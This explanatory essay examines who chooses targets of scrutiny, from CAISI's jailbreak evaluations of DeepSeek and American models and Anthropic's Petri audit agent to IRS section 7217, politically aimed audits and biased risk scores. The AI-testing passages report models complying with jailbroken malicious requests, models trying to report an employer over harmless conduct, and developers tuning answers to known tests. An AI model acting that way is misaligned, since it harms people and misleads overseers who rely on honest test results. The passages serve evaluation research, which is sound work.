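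In November 2026, the law firm WilmerHale told its clients in *Don't Try This in New York City* to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department, which has a new commissioner and more money and staff. The extra staff will make little difference to the enforcement of this law if they wait for complaints. They could use software to repeat the students' survey, then list the large employers that have published nothing and ask them why.

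### Governments that pick the developer

Governments can also test AI models themselves, in which case officials choose whose models to test. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does this testing. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, CAISI is to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with the Communist Party's talking points, and to publish the results as appropriate.

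At the end of September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Testers used the same common jailbreaking method on DeepSeek's models and American ones. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested.

The centre also chose which claims to test. It measured how often the models repeated misleading claims that the Chinese Communist Party favours, and the American models unsurprisingly did better. It had no equivalent test for claims that the American government favours. The results were useful to buyers who worry about Chinese propaganda, but buyers couldn't use them to judge which country's models are less biased overall.

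American models have had bad results too. In November 2024 CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, and its British counterpart reported that publicly available jailbreaks got past the built-in safeguards of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in most cases. They published a report on OpenAI's o1 the following month. In September 2025 CAISI described security flaws its staff had found in ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI had already fixed them.

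The two American companies had agreed to these tests, but testers didn't need DeepSeek's agreement because anyone can download its models. Like curl's maintainers, DeepSeek had given up control over who tests its work. This partly explains why the American developers could fix problems in private while the Commerce Secretary publicly warned against relying on DeepSeek. But politics clearly mattered too, because the White House had specifically asked for evaluations of Chinese models.

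The European Union's AI Act sets out some of the reasons for investigating general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of these models. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the Act's conditions for especially risky models. The office can then demand documents and evaluate the model, if necessary with access to the source code.

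Downstream providers are companies that build products on somebody else's model. They have a right to complain to the office if they think the model's developer has broken the rules, and must set out the facts and the provisions concerned. These companies know the models well, but a small firm may be afraid to accuse a supplier it depends on, while a firm that competes with its supplier might be too eager to complain. Ordinary users can complain only to national authorities, which don't supervise these models.

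The Commission can also act without an alert or a complaint, so the list of triggers doesn't limit it much. Its powers to enforce these rules took effect on 2 August 2026 and include fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

In the United States, government testing is still largely voluntary for AI developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law that would require frontier developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators inside their labs. The law would also let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

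Sacks's charge is a reason to look closely at who would write the tests, but it isn't an argument against testing. Much would also depend on who picks the testers. A developer that hires its own testers can look for lenient ones, while an official who assigns testers can send the harshest to a company the government dislikes. Assigning testers at random would avoid both problems.

What gets tested also depends on the testers' access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, observed that outside auditors of leading models had mostly been able only to send prompts and read the answers. Auditors who can also examine a model's inner workings and retrain it can find harmful abilities that never show up in ordinary answers. The developer's documents and internal test results can also help them work out where to look. If a law requires outside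 testing but lets the developer decide what testers may see, the developer would still control much of what is tested. Evaluators working inside the lab, as Amodei proposes, could see much more.

### The instructions given to an audit agent

AI agents now do some of this testing. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, starts from a seed instruction, which is a few sentences in plain English describing what to try. An auditor agent reads the instruction and invents a situation, such as a company with fake emails and tools. It then plays the user and talks to the target model over many turns. Another model, the judge, reads the conversation and scores it for problems such as deception or flattery. Anthropic supplied 111 seed instructions with the first version and tried them on 14 models.

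Whoever writes the seed instructions decides what the auditor looks for. An instruction to test whether a model hides an accounting mistake from its employer may uncover dishonesty, but it will probably reveal nothing about how the model treats a lonely teenager. Because the auditor improvises, it can encounter problems that nobody had in mind, but the judge may overlook any that aren't on its scoring list.

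Well-chosen seeds can also be very informative. In some of Anthropic's seeds, the auditor gave a model evidence that its employer was doing something harmless, such as dumping clean water in the ocean, but presented it as wrongdoing. Models sometimes tried to report it anyway. If all the seeds had been about real crimes, the same behaviour would have looked like good judgement.

Scores from such tests don't show how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, because people write the seeds to provoke misbehaviour. Casper and colleagues point out that results from prompts alone depend on how the evaluators design the prompts. They also warn that a developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Publishing the seeds lets developers train on them, but outsiders need to see the seeds to tell whether the tester went easier on one company than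 on another. A tester could publish most of the seeds and hold some back to check for this kind of training.

A hostile tester who runs even an ordinary seed hundreds of times will probably get a bad conversation to publish, even from a model that rarely misbehaves. Similarly, a critic who checks enough papers will find one that gets flagged. If the tester reported every run, readers could see how rare the bad conversation was.

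## Officials who choose a person first and search for an offence

A hostile tester of an AI model can publish an embarrassing conversation, but government officials who search for a person's faults can read tax returns, mortgage files and visa records that other critics can't get. They may also be able to fine, deport or prosecute the person over what they find. Americans have long worried most about officials using taxes this way, since most adults have to file a return under complicated rules.

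### Nixon's enemies list

In August 1971 John Dean, President Richard Nixon's White House counsel, wrote a memo about how to "use the available federal machinery to screw our political enemies". In 1972 Dean gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the IRS, a list of about 490 people who worked for or gave money to George McGovern, Nixon's opponent in that year's election. Dean asked the IRS to investigate them. Walters took the list to the Treasury Secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing, so Walters locked it in a safe. Congressional staff later found no evidence that the IRS had audited anyone because of the list.

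From 1969 the Special Service Staff, a unit inside the IRS, collected information on people and groups because of their politics and looked for tax violations. It often worked from names that the FBI supplied. It had files on more than 11,000 people and organisations when the IRS abolished it in 1973.

### What section 7217 forbids

*Democrats urge IRS watchdog to find out why a top lawyer* (Hussein, 2026) traces the ban on White House interference in audits to the Watergate scandal, though Congress passed the present law only in 1998, 24 years after Nixon resigned. That law, section 7217 of the *Internal Revenue Code* (govinfo), forbids certain officials to ask the IRS, directly or indirectly, to start or end an audit or other investigation of a particular taxpayer's tax liability. It applies to the president, the vice president, everyone who works in their executive offices, and the heads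 of the main government departments.

An IRS employee who gets such a request must report it to the inspector general for tax administration. Anyone who wilfully makes a forbidden request, or fails to report one, can be fined up to $5,000, imprisoned for up to five years, or both.

The law allows three kinds of written request. An official may forward a taxpayer's own request to the IRS or ask for tax records through the normal legal procedure, and the Treasury Secretary may make a request that follows from a change in tax policy. The ban does not cover the Attorney General, presumably because prosecutors sometimes need tax investigations. A president who passed a request through the Attorney General would still be making an indirect request, but somebody would have to prove that it came from the president.

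The words "particular taxpayer" leave another gap. An order to investigate everyone who funds political violence doesn't name a taxpayer, even if officials already know which foundation they will look at first.

Outsiders rarely hear these conversations, so the law relies on IRS employees to report them. Employees who keep quiet risk prison, but only if somebody else talks. Those who report a request may lose their jobs. According to Brookings' *Nonpartisanship*, fewer than 20 percent of Treasury employees surveyed in autumn 2025 were confident they could report a suspected violation without retaliation. Brookings also expects the government to reclassify 173 Treasury posts, which would strip the people in them of civil service protection.

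### The 2013 dispute over conservative groups

In May 2013 the inspector general reported that IRS staff had picked out applications for tax-exempt status from groups with "Tea Party", "Patriots" or "9/12" in their names, labels used by a conservative protest movement. Many of these groups waited more than a year for a decision, and some had to answer unnecessary questions about their donors.

The staff had a legitimate task, because the law limits how much campaigning such groups may do. They used names as a quick way to find applicants who might be political. Very little of this was automated. Employees compared applications with a shared list of warning signs, and such a list can single out one side even if nobody has a particular opponent in mind.

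The Senate Finance Committee investigated the IRS for two years. The Justice Department closed a criminal investigation in 2015 without charges, having found mismanagement but no proof of a political motive. In 2017 the inspector general reported that IRS staff had also looked for labels such as "Progressive", "Occupy" and "ACORN" (a defunct organisation that had campaigned for poor neighbourhoods), and that some of these groups had waited a long time too. That year the Trump administration settled lawsuits with dozens of Tea Party groups, and the IRS apologised to some of them.

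The later findings show that conservative groups were not the only ones the IRS delayed, but they don't show that it treated both sides equally. Of the 298 applications that the inspector general examined in 2013, 96 had one of the three conservative labels. We can't tell whether that share was too high without knowing how many groups of each leaning had applied and how much campaigning they did. Section 7217 didn't help the conservative groups, because investigators found no request from the White House.

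### Reported plans against left-leaning nonprofits

After the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-7, directing the IRS and other agencies to look into the funding of political violence. The next month *The Wall Street Journal* reported plans to make it easier for the IRS's criminal division to investigate left-leaning groups. According to beSpacific's summary of the report, *Trump Team Plans IRS Overhaul to Enable Pursuit of Left-Leaning Groups*, the plans would give IRS lawyers less say in criminal investigations, and a senior official had already drawn up a list of possible targets that included major Democratic donors. In a letter of protest, Senators Warren, Wyden and Schumer quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying his department had "started to compile lists".

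Bessent was then also acting head of the IRS, the agency that section 7217 forbade him to ask for audits. According to Rep. Lloyd Doggett's office, the *Journal* also reported that Trump had ordered Bessent to refer certain tax-exempt organisations to the Justice Department.

Kenneth Kies left his post as acting chief counsel of the IRS in July 2026. Political Wire's *Tax Official Ousted After Warning White House* (2026) quotes a *Journal* report, based on unnamed sources, that the administration forced him out after he warned that the White House risked breaking section 7217. He had reportedly argued in a meeting that a potential White House request would be illegal. The White House told the Associated Press that Kies was difficult to work with and not a team player.

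Both accounts could be true, since colleagues may find a lawyer difficult if he tells them their plan is a crime. Hussein reported that month that it was unclear which audits had worried Kies. Kies had recused himself from Trump's tax matters because he used to be Trump's private lawyer, so the request may have concerned somebody else. More than a dozen Democratic senators asked the acting inspector general to investigate. If the *Journal* is right, Kies did what Walters and Shultz had done in 1972. But section 7217 doesn't stop a president from replacing officials who would refuse.

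The *New York Post* then reported on 27 August that Bessent's aides were working on a "blueprint" to remove the tax-exempt status of left-leaning organisations. According to a letter from senators published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), those named included the Southern Poverty Law Center, the Council on American-Islamic Relations and the Open Society Foundations, which the financier George Soros founded. Officials reportedly wanted to finish much of the work before the November midterm elections. One complained to the *Post* that some people were "moving too slowly at the IRS", a remark House members quoted in a letter from Rep. Lloyd Doggett's office (2026).

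The House members wrote that section 7217 covers Treasury Secretary Bessent's staff. Their reading goes further than the text, which names department heads and White House employees but not a secretary's aides. An aide who passed on Bessent's wishes would be making an indirect request on his behalf, but one who acted alone might not break this law. The senators also asked whether the Treasury was relying on the exception for changes in tax policy.

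The administration says it aims to find the networks that pay for political violence, and a charity that finances crime should lose its tax exemption. Frank Bisignano, who now runs the IRS, testified that the agency had "never" acted on Trump's statements about his opponents and that they had "no influence". He also told a House committee that he was "100 percent" committed to an IRS that doesn't choose targets for political reasons. But by September he hadn't answered any of the 16 questions House members had sent him in April.

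Critics outside the Democratic Party include Walter Olson of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation. He wrote that the IRS isn't supposed to revoke tax exemptions on ideological grounds, and that people who protect their opponents' rights may be protecting their own.

### The criminal investigations and the protesters in Newark

On 17 November 2026 *The New York Times* reported on an internal IRS memo. According to Political Wire's *IRS Opens Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups* (2026), which relays the report, the IRS had opened at least four criminal investigations as part of the campaign against left-wing groups. The pages the newspaper saw didn't identify the groups or give the current status of the cases, so outsiders can't tell whether the IRS had evidence of a crime before it chose the groups.

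The memo gives more detail about demonstrations outside Delaney Hall, an immigration jail in Newark, New Jersey. *The IRS Has Launched at Least 4 Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups* (Walker, 2026), an article in the left-wing outlet Truthout, reports that the IRS worked with the FBI and reviewed protesters' financial information, including records from the payment app Venmo. Officials also examined organisations they believed were funding the protests. Investigators used facial recognition and tattoo databases to help identify some demonstrators.

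Software therefore helped to get the names, which Nixon's staff had needed before they could ask for anything. The Special Service Staff needed the FBI or an informant to say who had been at a protest, but investigators with a photograph and a large enough database can get a name from a face. People still decided which protest to look at, and Walker doesn't report whether they read the payment records themselves or had software search them.

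Police have good reason to identify someone who attacks a guard, but reading the payment records of people who only stood in the crowd is harder to justify. A payment app holds years of small transfers between friends, some with joking descriptions, and an already suspicious investigator could take seriously a joke about funding a riot.

### Exempting the president from audit

An official who can add a name to the list of targets may also be able to remove one. Section 7217 forbids requests to end an audit as well as to start one, and in 2026 critics of the section could point to a case of each kind.

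In January Trump sued the IRS for $10 billion because a contractor, Charles Littlejohn, had leaked his tax records to the press. In May Trump and the government announced a settlement. Todd Blanche, the acting Attorney General, signed a one-page document declaring the IRS and the Treasury "FOREVER BARRED and PRECLUDED" from pursuing claims based on tax returns that Trump or his company had filed before the settlement, according to CBS News' *DOJ's settlement with Trump bans IRS from taking action against him*. The bar also covered his sons, but not future returns.

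The IRS has a policy of examining every president's returns, which protects its staff from having to choose to audit the person who can replace the agency's leaders. Four days before Trump dropped the suit, Public Citizen (2026) warned the Justice Department that a settlement preventing these examinations would violate section 7217.

The ban excludes the Attorney General, so it may not cover Blanche, and much depends on whether Trump or someone in the White House asked for the term. *Attorney General Blanche's Purported Waiver of Pres. Trump's Past Tax Liabilities* (Parloff, DeBot and colleagues, 2026) discusses whether the people who negotiated the deal could face criminal charges, and how Congress might investigate its origins. The Justice Department, which signed the document, would have to bring any prosecution.

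On 13 July Judge Kathleen Williams, in Miami, barred Trump and his administration from citing the settlement in any future proceeding. American courts can decide a lawsuit only if the two sides are real opponents, and she found that Trump, as president, controlled both. Larson and Tillman (2026), in *Judge Rules Trump IRS Immunity Deal Has No ‘Basis in Law’*, report that no government lawyer had formally appeared in the case or answered the suit. Williams also imposed sanctions and sent her decision to bodies that discipline lawyers.

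The Justice Department denied any collusion. A spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the dispute was real, that Trump and his family were victims of admitted legal violations, and that they had received no money (*Judge bars Trump from using IRS immunity deal to evade investigation*, 2026). Trump's lawyers had argued that officials could have made the same agreement without a lawsuit.

Littlejohn pleaded guilty to the leak, but freedom from audit is a strange remedy for it, because the leak has no bearing on whether Trump paid the right amount of tax. Trump appealed (Bramwell, 2026, *Trump Appeals Ruling Against His IRS Audit Immunity Deal*), and on 29 September an appeals court refused to suspend Williams's order in the meantime (Law360, *11th Circ. Won't Pause Sanctions Against Trump In IRS Case*).

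The order prevents Trump from using the settlement as a shield, but it doesn't require the IRS to audit him. The agency normally has three years after a return is filed to demand more tax, so it could let him off by letting that time run out. An exemption like this is also much harder to notice than a hostile audit, whose target gets a letter and can complain. Williams re-examined this case only after 35 former judges wrote to her about it.

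### Mortgage records

Section 7217 covers only requests to the IRS. In 2025 Bill Pulte, head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, referred several of Trump's opponents to the Justice Department for possible mortgage fraud. His agency supervises Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that buy or guarantee a large share of American home loans.

The people he referred included Letitia James, the New York attorney general, who had sued Trump for fraud, and two Democratic members of Congress, Adam Schiff and Eric Swalwell. He also referred Lisa Cook, whom President Biden had appointed to the board of the Federal Reserve. All four denied wrongdoing.

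Most of the accusations were that someone had claimed more than one home as a main residence or misstated how they would use a house. Lenders charge less for a mortgage on a main home because people try harder to keep up the payments on it. A false statement on the form can be a crime, but an honest borrower's form may also turn out to be wrong because they moved, or because they signed a standard form that contradicts what the lender already knows.

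False claims of this kind are common. *Owner-Occupancy Fraud and Mortgage Performance*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia working paper by Ronel Elul, Aaron Payne and Sebastian Tilson, combines loan files with credit records to find buyers who promised to live in a house and apparently never moved in. It estimates that they made up about a third of all property investors. The conduct isn't harmless, since these borrowers defaulted at a rate 75 percent higher than investors who had declared themselves. In September 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that three members of Trump's own cabinet had each called more than one mortgaged home a main residence. They denied wrongdoing too, and some of these arrangements may be perfectly legal.

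The researchers' method shows that a computer could search all borrowers for suspicious cases. There is little sign that Pulte found James this way. His letter about her cited media reports, and he sent it about six weeks before Fannie Mae announced it would use software from the data company Palantir to detect fraud. When reporters asked how he had found his cases, he said he wouldn't discuss his sources. He maintained that he would refer anyone who committed mortgage fraud, whatever their politics.

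In James's case the search continued after the referral. Pulte's letter had concentrated on a house in Norfolk, Virginia, that she helped a relative buy in 2023. In October 2025 prosecutors charged her over a different Norfolk house, which she had bought in 2020. They alleged that she had rented it out after promising to use it as a second home, and that she would save about $19,000 over the life of the loan. Trump had publicly urged his Attorney General to act against James and Schiff, and no equivalent of section 7217 made that a crime.

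A judge dismissed the charges against James in November 2025 because the prosecutor who obtained them had been unlawfully appointed. Two grand juries then declined to charge her again. The dismissal did not settle whether she had broken the law or whether the government had singled her out, and singling out is difficult to prove in court. A referral can do a good deal of harm even without a conviction. Trump used the referral of Cook as grounds to fire her in August 2025, though she had not been charged, and a federal judge blocked the firing the following month.

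### Lists of protesters from outside groups

Pulte chose his own targets, whereas immigration officials in the spring of 2025 searched lists compiled by private groups for people to investigate. Evidence of this came out in *AAUP v. Rubio*, a lawsuit in which the American Association of University Professors and an association of Middle East scholars accused the government of punishing foreign students and academics for pro-Palestinian speech.

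Peter Hatch, a senior intelligence official at Immigration and Customs Enforcement, testified at the trial in July 2025 that his office had set up a team to work through about 5,000 names. Most came from Canary Mission, an anonymous website that publishes profiles of students and academics it accuses of hatred towards Israel, Jews or the United States. Others came from Betar, a militant Zionist group. The team wrote between 100 and 200 reports. Some went to the State Department, which can revoke visas.

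Hatch said that the government didn't work with Canary Mission or treat its website as an authority, and that his analysts checked the information themselves. Checking protects people from false entries, but not from unfair selection. A student who had written a harsh but truthful article about Israel would still be under investigation after the analysts confirmed the entry, while one who had written an equally harsh article about another country wouldn't have been on the list.

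People seem to have done most of this work. Hatch described analysts, some reassigned from other duties, searching databases and writing reports. Axios had reported in March 2025 that the State Department planned to use AI to scan the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders, but the work described in testimony about the lists didn't depend on any such system. It took a team to get through 5,000 names, and language models would largely remove that limit on staff capacity.

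On 30 September 2025, Judge William Young ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment. The government had denied having any policy of deporting people for their opinions. Young found that officials had tried to deport a few prominent critics of Israel to frighten the rest, rather than trying to deport them all. Officials didn't need to investigate many people to do this, as long as the other critics knew they could be next.

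In January 2026 Young ordered a remedy for noncitizen members of the two associations. If the government changes a member's immigration status, a court must presume the change was retaliatory unless the government shows a legitimate reason. The member therefore does not have to find out who chose them, or why.

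## Risk scores that choose targets

A risk score can pick a person no official has heard of. That removes the personal grudge Jackson worried about, but somebody still has to decide what the score measures and which records go into it.

### How a score picks a target

Suppose a city has 10,000 restaurants and enough inspectors for 2,000 visits. Staff collect the results of past inspections, along with what the city knew before each visit, such as the restaurant's earlier violations. They also choose a label, the outcome they want to predict, such as whether the inspector found a critical violation. A program looks for patterns that link the earlier information to the label and uses them to score every restaurant. Inspectors visit the 2,000 with the highest scores, so the cut-off depends on how many visits the inspectors can make.

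The label, which is the outcome a model is trained to predict, can change who gets inspected first. If the label is a critical violation, a café with a 40 percent chance of one ranks above a canteen with a 10 percent chance. But if the café serves 50 people a day and the canteen serves 1,000, the expected number of people exposed each day is 20 at the café and 100 at the canteen, so a model trained to predict exposure would rank the canteen first. Both labels are reasonable, and a diner or restaurant owner would rarely know which one the city had picked.

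*AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Its label, the outcome it was trained to predict, was future cost. Less money had historically been spent on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. A label closer to medical need would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The algorithm predicted costs well, so an auditor who accepted the label without question could have missed the problem. Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to ask who chose the label and what the alternatives were.

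### Race and the choice of tax returns

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on how a label affects scrutiny. It covers about 148 million US tax returns for 2014 and the 780,000 audits that followed.

The IRS doesn't record race, so researchers estimated it from each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood. The method starts with the Black share of the population, about 12 percent, and adjusts it for each clue. If a taxpayer's first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, the surname is twice as common, and Black people are four times as likely as others to live in the neighbourhood, the odds that the taxpayer is Black rise by a factor of 3 × 2 × 4 = 24. This raises the probability from 12 to about 77 percent.

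This calculation treats the clues as independent within each race, which isn't quite true. Elzayn and colleagues therefore checked the estimates against about 2.5 million North Carolina voter records that state race. They also calculated the audit gap with one method that tends to understate it and another that tends to overstate it. By these estimates, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

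Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to workers on low and middle incomes. By the lower estimate, the IRS audited 3.00 percent of Black claimants and 1.04 percent of others. Software selected most of the claimants for audit and did not use race as an input. The IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts, so the gap did not arise simply because Black claimants owed more.

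To find out why, the researchers needed to know what audits of other people would have found. They used nearly 72,000 IRS audits of randomly selected returns. They then simulated using different labels to pick 1.45 percent of the EITC returns in that sample, matching the IRS's actual audit rate for claimants. Some simulations used a model's predictions. Others ranked returns by what the random audits had found. No agency could do this in advance, but it shows which returns a perfect model would pick.

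| Rule for picking returns | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underreported tax per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Overclaimed credits, known | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Total underreported tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Total underreported tax, known | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

The IRS's main program for picking these returns looked for overclaimed credits, and a model used to look for the same thing produced nearly the same disparity as the real one. When the model was used to look for all underreported tax instead, the disparity reversed.

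The two labels lead to audits of different mistakes. To claim a child for the credit, a taxpayer must generally be related to the child and live with the child for more than half the year, so an unmarried man who helps support his partner's child usually can't claim that child. Auditors found wrongly claimed dependents on about 27 percent of Black claimants' returns and 16 percent of others'. The largest sums, however, were owed by people who hid so much business income that they appeared to qualify for the credit, and those people were disproportionately not Black.

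The label explains only part of the racial gap, since with either label the predictive model produced a larger gap than perfect knowledge would have. Missing data may be part of the reason. The IRS uses birth records to check whether a child belongs to the person claiming it, and those records more often lack the father's details when the claimant is Black. The software may therefore fail to match a real father to his child. According to TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), the IRS has since filled in many of the missing details for mothers, but more are still missing for fathers, especially Black and Hispanic ones.

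Changing the label would also mean longer and more expensive audits. The IRS spends about $23 auditing an ordinary EITC return and $370 on one with substantial business income. Thomas Hertz, an IRS employee and co-author of the study, told Thomson Reuters that its revenue estimates hold only for full audits of about 18 hours, while most EITC audits are done by mail and take about an hour and a half. He thought the IRS couldn't simply adopt the new rule. The 2024 version of the study estimates that the extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost, but it also says that the IRS would have to do fewer of these audits at first. Hertz's objection is a good reason to change the rule gradually, but it doesn't make the old label neutral. Congress doesn't require the IRS to put overclaimed credits ahead of other underreporting.

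### When past checks decide the next ones

An agency without random audits can train its model only on the cases it chose to check. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) works out the consequences in the case of a police officer who covers two districts.

Suppose two districts, North and South, have equal crime, but police records start with three crimes in North and two in South. Each day an officer visits one district, chosen with a probability equal to its share of the records, so North has a 60 percent chance of the first visit. Any crime the officer sees is added to the records and changes the next day's odds.

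A visit to North finds no more crime than a visit to South, but North gets more visits, so it adds more records. Nothing pulls the split of visits back to 50–50. If many cities ran this system, North's average share of visits would stay at 60 percent, but early luck would push each city's share up or down until it settled. The final share follows a beta distribution with parameters 3 and 2. North would end up with more than 80 percent of the visits in 18 percent of cities, and South would end up with the majority in 31 percent. Only 15 percent of cities would finish within five points of an even split.

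A strict cut-off makes this worse. If the officer always visits the district with more records, North gets every visit from the first day, and South can never catch up.

Small real differences between districts also grow. If visits find crime 10 percent of the time in one district and 11 percent in the other, the second eventually gets nearly all the visits. Ensign and colleagues simulated this using police records and estimates of drug use from Oakland, California. The district with more crime should have received 56.7 percent of the police, but it ended up with all of them. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

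Their correction is to discard some of what the officer finds. If North gets 90 percent of the visits, analysts drop 90 percent of the crimes the officer discovers there, and 10 percent of those in South. When North gets a share p of the visits and the two districts' crime rates are a and b, the expected number of records kept per day is

North: p × a × (1 − p)

South: (1 − p) × b × p

The factor p(1 − p) is the same in both lines, so new records build up in the ratio of a to b, whatever the police did before. An agency can apply this correction to the data it feeds into bought software without changing the software. In simulations with PredPol, a commercial policing program, the correction brought predictions close to the right split on average, though they remained noisy.

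If an officer makes 90 percent of visits to one of two districts with equal crime, correcting for the imbalance by discarding records removes 82 percent of the officer's discoveries. Analysts could instead keep every record and give less weight to those from the district with more visits, as survey statisticians do. Neither method works for a district that gets no visits, because it has no records to reweight.

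The correction also assumes that officers discover crime at the rate it occurs. If they stop people in North for drinking in the street and ignore it in South, the corrected file will still show more crime in North. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail without this assumption.

### Complaints as training data

An agency can use complaints to find places it hasn't checked, but the people who complain have prejudices too. Health departments in New York, Chicago and other American cities have searched Yelp reviews or tweets for words such as "sick" and "vomit" to help decide which restaurants to inspect.

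Daniel Ho and Kristen Altenburger of Stanford matched more than 77,000 New York inspections with phone complaints about food poisoning, and 13,000 Seattle-area inspections with Yelp reviews (Food Safety News, 2019). They found that customers complained more about Asian restaurants than about others with the same inspection score. A model that treats complaints as signs of danger would send inspectors to Asian restaurants more often than those scores justify.

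Ho and Altenburger doubt that diners notice things that inspectors miss, because most of the risk is in the kitchen and people tend to blame their last meal for an illness that usually takes days to appear. *Consumer Reviews and Regulation* (2024), a study of New York restaurants, found that reviews contain information about the kinds of hygiene that customers experience directly, but little about the rest. A health department could reasonably take a report of a cockroach on the table more seriously than a report of an upset stomach.

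The evidence that reviews predict dirty kitchens had its own selection problem. An earlier study of Seattle restaurants had reported 83 percent accuracy using the words in reviews. Altenburger and Ho (2019), in *Is Yelp Actually Cleaning Up the Restaurant Industry?*, found that the study had used only 612 of about 13,000 inspections, half with terrible scores and half with perfect ones, and that many of the perfect scores came from the same few restaurants. When they drew the clean restaurants at random, accuracy fell to 69 percent, slightly below the 71 percent they got using past inspections alone. In the full data, adding reviews did not significantly improve predictions that already used a restaurant's inspection history.

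Deleting cuisine from the data wouldn't solve the problem, because reviews can still reveal it, for example by mentioning dumplings. In *When Algorithms Import Private Bias into Public Enforcement* (2019), Altenburger and Ho tested a method that includes the sensitive trait during training and then averages it out of the score. The method can fail when the groups differ a lot in other ways, because the model must extrapolate to combinations that are rare in the training data, such as a steakhouse whose reviews mention dim sum. Chicago used a simpler safeguard, training its inspection model only on routine visits and leaving out those that followed complaints.

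### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The harm a score does also depends on what happens to the people it picks. From 2013, the Dutch tax authorities used a model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of being inaccurate. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), applicants without Dutch citizenship got higher risk scores. The model also adjusted itself as it processed more cases.

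When the model selected parents, the authorities suspended their benefits and investigated them. The official who handled a case could not see what had produced the score. Karanicolas (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, warns that human review of automated decisions is not always meaningful. Review can hardly be meaningful when the reviewer doesn't know why the model selected a family.

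Parents had to supply more evidence, but the authorities often refused to tell them what was missing. A forgotten signature or a late payment could lead to a demand to repay large sums at once. The authorities had to show that fraud detection paid for itself, which gave them a reason to recover money even when an accusation was wrong. The authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of people, and some families lost their homes. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021.

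Amnesty International blames the model for only part of the harm. The repayment rules would also have ruined families chosen at random, but the model singled out foreigners.

Redress has taken years. Officials had assessed all applications, more than 69,000, by the end of 2025, according to a government letter to the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. Figures published by its upper house, the Eerste Kamer (2026), show that the state had paid more than €1.7 billion, with an average of about €40,400 for each parent it recognised as a victim. Some parents were still seeking compensation for further losses. In a 2026 letter in the Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's official publications, the cabinet answered questions about whether it had paid some people too much.

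American tax audits are milder, but the IRS typically freezes a refund during an audit and generally rejects the claim if the taxpayer doesn't reply. Elzayn and colleagues note that failing to reply doesn't necessarily mean the claim was wrong, and that Black taxpayers are more likely not to reply. An agency that trained a model on such cases would be treating a missing reply as a proven error.

### Do scores find more?

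The argument for risk scores is that they find more harm per check, so an agency can bother fewer people who did nothing wrong. In the simulations by Elzayn and colleagues, returns that the model picked for overclaimed credits had claimed $5,144 too much on average. The average EITC claim in 2014 was $2,122, and the government pays out about a quarter of EITC money in error, so a random audit of a claimant might find about $500. The gap is about tenfold, though the comparison is rough because the first figure covers three credits and the second covers only one. Economists have similarly argued that better targeting of workplace inspections could prevent more injuries.

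The gains look smaller for restaurants. In the full Seattle data, Altenburger and Ho found that inspection history identified the worst restaurants with 67 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Chicago's model was meant to get inspectors to serious violations sooner. *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (Singh, Shah and colleagues, 2021) examined how long it took to find a critical violation and concluded that the model treated inspections unequally, so the average gain is not shared equally.

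A good hit rate can also hide such differences. In the tax simulations, 89 percent of the returns that the credit model picked contained some underreporting, compared with 90 percent for the model that aimed at total tax. An agency that tracked only this rate would see almost no difference between the models, even though the credit model picked Black claimants 2.6 times as often as other claimants and the total-tax model picked them about a quarter as often.

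The IRS has been trying to reduce the disparity in its audits without finding less unpaid tax. According to an advisory letter to the Treasury Department (2024), the agency used to take a fixed number of cases from each stream of returns, even when the remaining ones were unpromising, and now adjusts the number as returns come in. The agency also introduced a new scoring model for EITC returns in 2024 and designed two machine-learning trials. The first, which started in August 2024, tests whether audits by post can catch false business expenses. If they can, that would partly answer Hertz's objection about cost.

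In May 2025 TIGTA reported that the IRS had no results from these changes yet and had not defined what would count as success. The agency planned to estimate the race of audited taxpayers from their names and addresses. In *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, McCartan, Fisher and Goldin (2023) found that errors in this method generally make disparities look smaller than they are.

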